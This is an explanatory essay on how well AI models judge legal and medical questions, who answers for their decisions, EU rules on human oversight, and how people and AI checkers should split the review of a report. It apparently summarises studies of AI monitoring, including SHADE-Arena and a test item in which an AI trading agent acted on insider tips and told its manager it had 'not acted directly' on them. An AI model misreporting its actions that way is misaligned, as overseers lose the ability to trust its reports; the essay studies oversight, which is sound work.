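Agreement with ordinary speakers is a better test when the question is what people mean. US courts often interpret a law or contract by the ordinary meaning of its words. In a 2024 opinion, the federal judge Kevin Newsom asked why judges couldn't use ChatGPT to find that meaning (Kieffaber, 2026). His case raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. If ordinary speakers wouldn't call it landscaping, a model that does is wrong about the ordinary meaning.

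Evidence is mixed on how well models judge the ordinary meaning of legal language. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models' legal interpretations were unstable and differed from people's. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites other work in which models replicated ordinary people's judgements quite accurately. A survey could test a particular model on a particular phrase, but it couldn't settle whether courts ought to go by ordinary meaning, which lawyers dispute.

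Sometimes the standard is a profession's opinion. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in which 16 law professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons of answers to students' questions about contract law. They preferred AI answers to those of other professors, and flagged 3.53 per cent of the AI answers as harmful, against 12.06 per cent of the professors' answers (Salinas et al., 2026). The professors decided what counted as harmful. Relying on their judgement seems reasonable for teaching, since students need to learn which arguments lawyers accept, but it wouldn't show that an accepted argument is just.

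Experts were much harsher when models had to do a judge's work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 extracted dates, parties and procedural steps with over 97 per cent accuracy, but the human judges who marked the exam found severe faults in its legal analysis. One comment was that its work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". GPT-4.1 is now old, and newer models may do better.

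Predictions of a court's decisions can be checked, because the court eventually rules. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four models on every case that the US Supreme Court heard in its 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, though the usual measures overstated their performance. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could judge the cases well, because it would have predicted the court's wrong rulings too.

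### AI models and federal judges on the same cases

Researchers have also given AI models cases that real judges decided under experimental conditions. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Kloehn had about thirty US federal judges spend 55 minutes on the first of these cases, an appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. They varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically. The portrayal of the defendant influenced the judges' decisions, but precedent had no clear effect.

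In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a case that judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges had followed sympathy rather than precedent, but GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Prompting it to act more like the judges made little difference. GPT-4o behaved like the 91 law students who worked on the same case in *Can law students replace judges in experiments of judicial decision making* (2024).

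In this experiment, the researchers decided that the defendant's character was legally irrelevant, so a judge who responded to it had made an error. By that standard, GPT-4o did better than the judges. But Posner and Saran point out that most people wouldn't consider the students qualified to be judges, and they leave open whether GPT-4o's closer attention to the law made it a better or worse judge. People who think judges should only apply the law have good reason to welcome the result, while those who want judges to show mercy when the law is too harsh have reason to worry.

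The finding about human judges may not hold in other cases. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) asked 61 federal judges to decide a lawsuit about a car accident. They found no effect of sympathy on the decisions and, at best, weak evidence that the law influenced them.

Posner and his collaborators later had newer models decide a case of this kind, in which the judge must work out which state's law applies. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of Posner's April 2026 lecture, the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes, while the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. When a fixed rule determines which state's law applies, there is something close to an answer key, so the result is good evidence that AI can check this step. Some of the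 judges had to apply a more flexible standard instead, and they might have departed from the expected answer because they were using the discretion it gave them.

Sympathy may also influence models' judgements. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested whether models see people as more moral because they have been victims, and found an elevated effect. The models avoided some human biases, but their answers varied so much between models and between runs that the paper advises against using them to assist judges yet.

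### Who answers for the decision

If the screening programme misses a woman's cancer, she may want to know why the threshold was 40. The committee's members can explain their reasons at a public meeting, and voters or ministers can replace them. A model can also produce reasons, but she can't hold it responsible for them. Posner gives a similar reason for wanting people to decide even the closest court cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

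Some American judges agree. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports an appeals court's response to a judge who had told a newspaper that he used AI while working on an election case. The court quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", and said the public mustn't think federal judges are outsourcing to AI. This concern about public perception would remain even if the AI's judgement were excellent.

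One reply is that people who answer for their decisions still make them badly. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a 2011 study of parole hearings in which favourable rulings became less common as a session went on, then more common again after the judges' meal breaks. Other researchers have objected that the order of the cases wasn't random, so hunger or tiredness may not explain the pattern. If they do, some prisoners stayed in prison because of when their hearing took place, and we can tell that this is wrong without knowing the correct ruling in each case.

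Another reply is that whoever adopts an AI system can be held accountable for it. Laboratory machines already apply thresholds to thousands of blood samples, and few patients object that no official considered their sample individually. The people who set the threshold are responsible for all the results. A health minister could likewise adopt a value of w that an AI system proposed, defend it in parliament and lose her job over it.

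This reply works well for a single number that the minister can understand and change. It works less well if the system makes a new trade-off for each patient, since the minister then has to answer for thousands of value judgements she hasn't seen. Asking the system for its reasons may not help, since Posner says it isn't clear that the reasons AI systems give are the ones that produce their decisions, though he sees a similar gap between how human judges decide and how they justify their decisions in public.

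The argument from accountability therefore supports having a person choose the value judgement, or at least endorse it in a form specific enough to defend. It doesn't require a person to apply that judgement each time. A committee could set w, and a machine could then apply the threshold in the same way to every case.

### Values that people form by deliberating

A committee member may at first think that false alarms are trivial and that w should be 150, then lower it to 60 after hearing from a man who spent six weeks thinking he had cancer. If an AI system had asked for her view that morning, its report would have been accurate then but out of date by evening. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that value judgements need human input especially in unfamiliar situations, where AI can't reliably determine what people want.

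A very good model might predict that she would settle on 60. She would still have little reason to accept that number unless she weighed the considerations herself, and she might then reach a different one. The model can help her weigh them without giving a verdict. It could make the best case for each of the three thresholds, or describe what a false alarm is like for people who can't attend the meeting.

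But people don't have time to deliberate about everything, and they may reasonably choose to delegate. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform, which it promises will deliver faster and much cheaper decisions. In his lecture, Posner raised the possibility that AI judging will catch on in private disputes before it does in courts. Two companies arguing over an invoice may care more about a quick answer than about working out what fairness requires.

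When people delegate a decision to an AI, their consent matters because they bear the result. Consent is weaker when a customer accepted AI arbitration in the small print of a phone contract, and a patient whose cancer was missed by a screening programme never gave any. People can delegate decisions about their own interests much more easily than decisions about how to trade one stranger's interests against another's.

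### The same verdict everywhere

If scientific journals all used one AI reviewer, they would tend to reject the same unusual papers. A similar problem could arise with value judgements. Suppose twenty regions each set their own screening threshold, some at 60 and others at 20. After ten years, patients can compare the results and argue for a change. If all twenty regions ask the same model instead, they may adopt the same threshold, and the public may stop noticing that there was a choice.

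Using models from different companies might not restore much variety. Huang found that the models he tested broadly agreed on which dilemmas most favoured a cost-benefit course, although Gemini 3 Flash consistently ranked them in a different order.

Differences between regions can also harm people. If a region with a threshold of 60 misses a man's cancer that the region next door would have found, the public debate those differences encourage may not make up for the harm to him. Courts have the same problem, and appeals courts exist partly to stop judges from treating similar people differently.

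Whether uniformity is good seems to depend on whether people have settled the value in question. Once a region has chosen w, it should want every clinic to apply it the same way. But while people still disagree about w, a single AI verdict could end the debate before any side has persuaded the others.

### What European law reserves to people

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that a contract makes necessary, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

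An AI system that decided by itself who got a biopsy would probably fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. Because the system would use health data, the clinic would need suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The committee makes the value judgement when it chooses the threshold, but the article doesn't seem to cover that choice because it is a general rule.

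Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to make or confirm each decision. But for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

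The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they help judges to interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. Under Recital 61, AI may support judges but not replace them, because "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The recital also treats AI used in arbitration as high-risk if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but don't create duties by themselves.

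The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as those in courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

None of these provisions depends on evidence that people decide more accurately. Article 14 even requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Suppose an AI system with a threshold of 40 misses 15 cancers. A radiologist who can overrule it finds three of those but wrongly dismisses six that the system had flagged. With this human oversight, the clinic misses 18 cancers instead of 15. It may still have good reasons to keep the radiologist, such as giving patients someone who can explain a decision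 and change it. But it should tell the people making that choice about the three extra missed cancers, so they can weigh them against the benefits.

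## What happens when people review with AI help

Real reviewers can make an AI's judgements less accurate, as the radiologist did in the hypothetical cancer screening example. People with AI help often judge better than people alone, but seldom better than the AI alone. Seeing the AI's answer also tends to make them worse at judging the cases it gets wrong. Some ways of presenting AI advice reduce this problem, mainly by letting people form their own view first or by giving them evidence without a verdict.

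*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. As models improve, the AI will more often be the better of the two.

### People correct fewer errors after seeing the AI's answer

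Complementarity means that a person and an AI together judge better than either does alone. Shi and colleagues compared three-person groups with AI models, and also tested whether anyone can achieve complementarity in practice. They recruited 416 raters through the online recruitment site Prolific and took the most common answer in each group as the group's answer. Across the 3,957 items, the groups were right 62.5 per cent of the time and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3 per cent of the time. The groups were right and the model was wrong on 12.7 per cent of the items, so someone who always knew which answer to trust would score 78.0 per cent.

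Some raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short reason. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 per cent. The groups' accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on the items Sonnet got right, but fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on the items it got wrong.

That works out to about 190 more right answers where Sonnet was right and about 220 fewer where it was wrong. The extra 190 add nothing for someone who already has Sonnet's answers, while the lost 220 are the kind a human reviewer is there to provide.

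In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving several insider tips. Its report to its manager mentioned the tips but claimed it had "not acted directly" on them. According to the answer key, the report wasn't deceptive because it disclosed the tips' role, and all three people who worked alone agreed. Three others read Sonnet's arguments for both answers and all called the report deceptive, though they were less confident than the people who worked alone. The key is debatable, but the example shows that reviewers can follow the AI even when they have doubts.

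Shi and colleagues also had the model Gemini 3 Flash split each item into smaller questions and answer the ones it was confident about, leaving the rest to people. On the items Gemini got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. They often had nothing left to answer, since for items about culture Gemini had already answered 96 per cent of the smaller questions.

These comparisons don't establish that the AI help caused the drop. Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. They also corrected a mistake on one set of questions, where using votes from about seven people per item instead of three had made unassisted people look better. The raters weren't specialists, and neither model is among the strongest of autumn 2026. Still, the pattern appeared with both kinds of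 help, and a randomised experiment with clinicians found something similar.

### Values, culture, fairness and deception

The pattern varied between subjects. This table shows the percentage of right answers on the items that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing. Routing means using a rule to decide, for each item, whether to take the AI's answer or the people's.

| Subject | Items | People alone | Sonnet alone | People who saw Sonnet's suggestions | Best of three routing rules | Perfect choice between people and Sonnet |
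|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 412 | 46.1 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 |
| Culture | 1,227 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 83.7 |
| Fairness | 58 | 37.9 | 84.5 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 |
| Deception (Liar's Bench) | 371 | 46.9 | 46.6 | 42.0 | 48.0 | 61.5 |
| Deception (SHADE-Arena) | 106 | about 61 | 68.9 | 66.0 | 69.8 | 84.9 |

The values items asked which of two chatbot replies a particular user had preferred. The raters didn't see the earlier conversation, and both they and Sonnet did about as well as chance. When two people guess at random, at least one is right 75 per cent of the time, so a perfect-choice score of 70.4 doesn't show that people understood something about values that Sonnet missed. Some of the 12.7 per cent overall may also be luck, and no routing rule can pick out lucky guesses.

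People may have shown real insight when the two replies were almost identical. On those pairs, they were right in 42 of their 67 disagreements with Sonnet, while Sonnet was right in 75 of the 103 disagreements on the other pairs. But Shi and colleagues found this pattern by looking through the results afterwards, so it needs a new test.

For the culture questions, raters marked several proposed answers to each question as true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one answer as true, people were right in 96 of their 119 disagreements with it. When it marked exactly one as true, Sonnet was right in 133 of 153 disagreements. This suggests asking a person whenever Sonnet marks more than one answer as true. However, 1,141 of the 1,227 questions had exactly one true answer, so the rule may work only on this test.

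The fairness questions came from legislation and medical sources, so they had documented answers and probably tested knowledge more than moral judgement. Sonnet did far better than people did without help. Seeing its suggestions raised people's accuracy by 31 points, but they still scored 15.5 points below Sonnet alone, so having them review its answers would have made the results worse.

On the deception tasks, people helped most by dismissing false alarms. Among the Liar's Bench reports on insider trading, people cleared 31 honest ones that Sonnet had wrongly flagged, and wrongly flagged only two that Sonnet had cleared. Sonnet caught four deceptive reports that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed. In SHADE-Arena, where reviewers judge whether an AI agent is behaving suspiciously, the answer key isn't always reliable. In one case, people seemed to have followed an AI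 verdict that the key marked as wrong, but the researchers read the transcript and found that the agent had done what the AI described.

### Choosing whose answer to use

Without access to the correct answers, a routing rule has to identify the items where the person is right and the AI is wrong. Shi and colleagues tested routing in 260 combinations of task, model, type of help and measure of confidence. On average, routing did 0.3 points worse than using the better single source throughout, even though they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the results.

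The rules relied on confidence, which is only a rough guide to whether an answer is right. If you pick one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet at random, Sonnet's stated confidence will be higher for the right one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Some rules rarely chose the people's answers, and one always chose Gemini's, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made. Rules that chose people more often gained more corrections but also replaced more right answers with wrong ones.

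One simple rule did raise accuracy on the test items slightly, from 67.0 to 67.9 per cent. It used the people's answer if they agreed with one another more than Sonnet's five attempts did, and Sonnet's answer otherwise. Choosing perfectly between the two answers for each item would have reached 79.1 per cent.

Xu and colleagues had found a similarly small gain in May 2026. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9 per cent of their items, groups of lay raters on 49.9 per cent, and the best combination of the two on 69.3 per cent. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items. The 0.4-point gain could easily be noise, since the researchers estimated that their study had only about a 5 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small.

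They also tested AI help on the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Showing people its two likeliest answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be chance. Splitting the items into smaller questions raised accuracy by 25 points on items about long texts but made no difference on three deception tasks. In those tasks, the model's questions covered the surface content of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and never whether the AI in the conversation was being deceptive. This part of the test had only 122 items, so the result for each task rests on few questions. But the failure on deception suggests that anyone who splits up a review should check that the parts still include the original question.

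Shi and colleagues later wrote instructions based on Xu and colleagues' findings about which tasks people or AI do better. GPT-5.4-mini used these instructions to choose between its own answers and people's, and scored about a point lower than if it had always used its own, although the difference could be due to chance. Knowing where people did better in one study may therefore not help much in another.

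### When two checkers miss the same error

Suppose two checkers each miss 20 per cent of flawed memos. If their misses were independent, both would miss 20 per cent of 20 per cent, or 4 per cent. But a flaw that one checker finds hard to spot is often hard for the other too. An error that both overlook is a shared miss, and its frequency depends on how strongly the misses are correlated:

share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

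- m is the share of flawed items that each checker misses.
- r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both always miss the same items.

Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors, and 0.41 between people's and a model's. If two checkers' errors had a correlation of 0.60, they would both miss the same 13.6 per cent of the flawed memos, more than three times as many as if their errors were independent. At 0.41, they would both miss the same 10.6 per cent. These correlations cover all errors on questions that are hard for models, so the correlations for missed flaws in memos might differ.

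A less accurate second checker can therefore be the better choice. If a person misses 25 per cent of the flaws, and their misses have a correlation of 0.41 with the first model's, the two together would miss 12.1 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent if the second checker were a model that misses only 20 per cent. In Shi and colleagues' study, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did in seven of the eight sets of questions, despite being less accurate than Gemini overall.

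This advantage may disappear if the person sees the AI's answer first. Shi and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that when people saw Sonnet's suggestions, the correlation between their errors and Sonnet's rose from about 0.39 to about 0.62, which would make a human reviewer about as redundant as a second model.

### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

People might correct more errors if they had time to look things up. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each one, the freelancers made a guess, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final answer.

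GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, and the freelancers ended up being right about 74 per cent of the time. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what a person already believes. A freelancer who confirmed some true detail in GPT-4's explanation may have counted that as support for its conclusion.

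Half the freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer, but this didn't improve their accuracy. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the questions would steer a non-expert in a useful direction. Some freelancers received a $15 bonus for each right answer, but their confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers still rose.

Ten other people did the same task without seeing any AI answers and were right 73 per cent of the time. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and another two did worse than nearly everyone. These results suggest that the choice of reviewer can matter more than whether they have AI help. They don't show that people do equally well without AI, because the group was small and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random.

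In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people each discussed four questions with an older OpenAI model, which had got exactly three of the four right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. They did better than the others when the model had been wrong, so reading both arguments seemed to help, but this comparison wasn't part of the original plan. Their overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher, and neither group beat the model's 75 per cent.

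In some reviews, a person may also need to admit that they can't tell. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people are less willing to do this when they have AI advice, even if the advice is wrong. People were more willing to withhold judgement when money was at stake, with or without AI advice.

### Do experts resist bad advice better?

Experts resist wrong AI advice better than beginners, but it can still mislead them badly. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

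*AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations. In another trial, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than doctors without it, but they took longer and didn't consistently do better than GPT-4 alone.

Wrong advice may be especially persuasive when it comes with a source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI help raised the accuracy of 46 doctors from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But they resisted wrong advice 92 per cent of the time when it had no supporting citation and only 35 per cent when it did. The doctors themselves judged whether a citation supported the advice, so some may have read the source generously because they already found the advice convincing.

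The best result for experts comes from a trial in which eight pathologists diagnosed the same lung samples with and without AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that a correct diagnosis became wrong with AI help in only 0.6 per cent of observations, and that improvements were more common. That rate would depend partly on how often the AI was wrong, so it isn't comparable with the radiologists' results on deliberately wrong suggestions. In 93 observations, a pathologist using AI gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. In 81 of these, the pathologist had also been wrong without it, so the AI probably didn't introduce most of these errors.

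### Ways of showing AI advice that preserve corrections

People seem to judge better when they see the AI's evidence without its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on people fact-checking AI answers. They relied too much on the AI when shown its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when shown only search results and evidence. In the same study, using the AI's confidence to combine its ratings with people's worked better than either alone. So routing can work on a particular task, even though Shi and colleagues couldn't make it work consistently across many tasks.

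The AI can also help people weigh several answers without recommending one, an approach called evaluative AI. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this on people who had to choose the right legal provision when reporting illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, people using evaluative AI chose correctly 28 percentage points more often than people who got a conventional recommendation with an explanation.

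Explanations can also help if they make the answer easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance if checking the AI's answer was much easier than solving the problem alone. This may be why AI help worked well in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Courts can give a default judgment when a defendant never responds to a lawsuit. Reviewers in this study checked whether cases met each of several requirements for one. People alone did worse than the AI on every requirement, but people with AI help did better than the AI alone on most of them. They caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations but followed some.

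Reviewers can also commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but people may then ignore good advice too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and could revise their ratings after seeing an AI judge's. They changed 21 per cent of their ratings when the AI's rating contained a planted error and 17 per cent when it was correct. The experts were fairly well protected from the AI's mistakes but gained little from its correct ratings.

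Human and AI judgements can be combined without relying on people to revise theirs. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) recommends that a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer, and that a person who hasn't been influenced by the AI approve the final choice. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, this did better than giving people AI advice with explanations, except when people were no more accurate than a coin toss, because their independent judgement then had nothing to add.

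Independent judgements are useful only as long as people can still do the work unaided. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewers who rely on AI for long periods lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes, and that people who must approve one action after another stop paying close attention. Their paper draws on earlier research about automation and doesn't measure how quickly either happens to people who check arguments. An employer could find out by regularly giving reviewers some cases without AI help and comparing the share of mistakes they catch with the previous year's.

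## How to divide one review between AI checkers and people

Suppose a consultant uses AI to help write a 40-page report for a hospital board about screening for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses currently use their judgement to decide who gets a blood test for it. The consultant proposes that nurses instead score every patient twice a day on temperature, pulse, breathing and blood pressure, and test anyone who scores 5 or more. The report contains a short derivation, 60 citations, code that analyses 20,000 past admissions, and a recommendation to adopt the rule on every ward.

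In the analysis, one scoring catches 60 per cent of patients with sepsis. According to the derivation, "by a standard argument" a second scoring catches 60 per cent of the patients the first missed, so the two together catch 84 per cent.

AI checkers can do the first reading of most of this report. People have to say what question it should answer, examine the few steps the recommendation depends on, and weigh the harms.

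### Writing down what would make the report wrong

Before opening the full report, people who know the wards read its summary and write down the board's question. The board asked whether the rule would get patients treated sooner than the nurses' judgement does. They then list what would make the report wrong:

- It shows only that the score predicts sepsis, which is a different question.
- The past records include measurements taken after a doctor had already begun treatment.
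- Both scorings miss the same patients.
- The extra blood tests delay everyone else's results.

The list is most useful for finding omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A checker with "laboratory delays" on its list can search for any mention of them and report if there is none. Listing facts first helped AI judges find omissions in medical notes. It is reasonable to expect a similar benefit from a list that people write for a policy report, but that result doesn't show it directly.

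### Who reads first and who decides

| Part | Who reads first | Who decides | What a verdict must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A board member | The board | The board's question and the report's, side by side |
| Derivation | A statistician and an AI checker, separately | The statistician | Every assumption, and what changes if it is false |
| Citations | Software, then an AI checker | A doctor, for flagged and crucial sources | The supporting passage, copied from the source |
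| Code | Software runs it and an AI checker reads it | The statistician | A test that anyone can rerun |
| Omissions | An AI checker, using the list | A ward doctor | Where the report covers each item, or "absent" |
| Weighing of harms | The board | The board | The board's reasons |

A copied passage is better evidence for a citation than a page number because software can search the source for the passage and a doctor can read it in seconds. A page number alone isn't enough. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers swapped entries in a table of facts taken from published sources, and the model accepted all 40 wrong entries and gave page numbers in support.

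The hospital should also make the checker open each source, since a checker that can look things up may not do so. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI-written briefs about company accounts. In 96 per cent of its reviews, the model looked up either none or all of the nine figures, depending largely on how common errors were according to the prompt. It opened a line that exposed a wrong figure 20 times, and corrected the figure each time.

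Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, found that Claude Code also never downloaded cited papers, though it could. Their own system, Skepthical, is required to retrieve them. On astrophysics papers it caught 46.7 per cent of planted citation errors, against 26.7 per cent for Claude Code with the same instructions. On machine-learning papers it had no advantage, perhaps because the models' training already covered that literature. Even with retrieval, Skepthical missed about half the citation errors, so a doctor should open the crucial sources whatever the checker reports.

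Detailed instructions help AI checkers review the derivation and the code. When Zubeldia and colleagues replaced a one-sentence request for a referee report with full instructions, Claude Code began writing scripts to test calculations. It caught 61.0 per cent of all errors in the astrophysics papers, up from 28.8 per cent.

#### Recording a view before seeing the AI's

People correct fewer AI errors once they have seen the AI's answer, so the statistician writes a line about each key step before she reads the AI checker's verdict. For the derivation, she might write, "84 per cent looks too high. A patient without a fever will probably score low both times." If the AI checker then accepts the step as a standard calculation, she already has a specific reason to question it.

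She can settle it with the past records. If the second scoring caught only a quarter of the patients the first missed, the two together caught 70 per cent, not 84.

The reviewers in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) similarly judged each item alone, without seeing the AI models' verdicts, and discussed it only afterwards. People who form a view first may then ignore good advice, so the statistician should write down her reason whenever she overrules the checker.

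### Planting errors to test the checker

Someone outside the review plants 20 errors in copies of the report: five each in the derivation, the citations and the code, and five deletions. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes useful types of error, such as a figure in the abstract that contradicts the results, or a claim that goes beyond the evidence. In this report, that person might change 60 per cent to 66 only in the summary, or delete the sentence saying that the analysis left out patients who changed wards. Spreading the errors over five copies, four in each, keeps the report believable.

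If the checker finds 17 of the 20, its catch rate is 85 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 64 to 95 per cent, so it could be missing anywhere from one such error in 20 to more than one in three. If all three misses are deletions, it found only two of the five deletions, and its catch rate for them could be anywhere from about 12 to 77 per cent. A checker with these results is good enough for a first reading, but its catch rate for deletions is much too uncertain for it to replace the ward doctor's search for omissions.

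The result also depends on how well the errors are hidden. Litvak had to replace his first set of errors because the models found them too easily. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, add that such a test measures only how well a checker detects the kinds of error planted. For those kinds, planting errors is a well-tried way to compare checkers.

The hospital also needs to count false alarms, preferably on an older report that experts have already examined closely. The false-alarm rate may vary a lot between parts. On unaltered papers, Zubeldia and colleagues' AI judges and software rejected 30 per cent of the mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning, but only 3 per cent of the general objections. The hospital can then put both error rates into the review-cost formula to estimate how much reading the checker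 saves.

*To Err Is Human* used both kinds of test. Its checker found 60 per cent of 90 planted errors, and the researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 problems it reported in published papers.

#### Testing the people as well

A correct flag helps only if somebody acts on it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food-aid payments, assumes that reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors they look at. If the same rate held at the hospital and the checker caught 85 per cent of errors, reviewers would correct only 68 per cent of all errors.

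The 80 per cent figure is an assumption, but the hospital can measure its own by giving its reviewers the altered copies. Gan and Gan recommend testing people with and without the checker, on both sound and flawed cases, though they present this as a proposal that has not been validated. The same test could compare this whole sequence with the hospital's usual review. None of the published protocols in this section includes that comparison.

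### Auditing what the checker accepted

To show that a checker misses fewer than about 1 per cent of errors, it must be tested on some 300 flawed items and catch every one. No single report contains that many. If one citation in 50 is wrong, people would have to read about 15,000 citations to find 300 wrong ones.

Reading 300 citations that the checker accepted is much easier, but it measures how many accepted citations are wrong, not what share of the errors the checker catches. If all 300 are sound, probably fewer than 1 per cent of the accepted citations are wrong. But if only 2 per cent of all the citations were wrong to begin with, a checker that caught just half of the errors could produce the same result.

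The sepsis report has only 60 citations. Suppose the checker accepts 50 of them, and a doctor opens 20 of those at random and finds nothing wrong. As many as five of the other 30 could still be wrong, at 95 per cent confidence. A random sample can reveal that a checker makes many mistakes, but the doctor must still read every source that the recommendation depends on.

Random audits have found errors in material that had passed earlier checks. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, three reviewers examined 400 of 6,913 accepted test items and found that 11 hadn't been altered as intended. At that rate, about 190 of the 6,913 would have the same fault.

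The sample should also include objections that an AI system raised and then dismissed. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, had AI models propose possible errors in AI-written medical notes and had two models try to refute each one. A physician, who was one of the researchers, judged a mixture of confirmed and dismissed errors without knowing which was which. The physician upheld 20 of the 21 confirmed errors, but also judged all nine dismissed ones to be genuine. Those nine came from errors the models had rated important, so they don't show how often dismissals are wrong in general.

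The instruction given to the refuting models largely determined which proposed errors they confirmed. They confirmed 9.3 per cent of a set of proposed errors when the instruction was strict and 79.0 per cent when it was lenient. A hospital that uses one AI system to filter another's objections should therefore have staff read some of the discarded objections before it settles on the wording of the instruction.

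### Estimating how many errors remain

Two reviewers who read the same report separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose the AI checker finds 24 real errors, a person finds 15, and 12 of them are the same. The AI found 12 of the person's 15, or 80 per cent. If it found 80 per cent of all the errors, its 24 imply a total of 30:

estimated total = errors found by the AI × errors found by the person / errors found by both

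Together they found 27 different errors, so about three remain. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, recommend a small-sample correction for software inspections, but it barely changes the estimated total here. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the number of remaining errors could, by chance alone, be anywhere from zero to about eight.

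The main assumption is that the errors one reviewer finds are no easier than average for the other to find. If both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the estimate is too low. If the report also has ten omissions that neither reviewer could notice, the formula still gives 30, and 13 errors remain instead of three.

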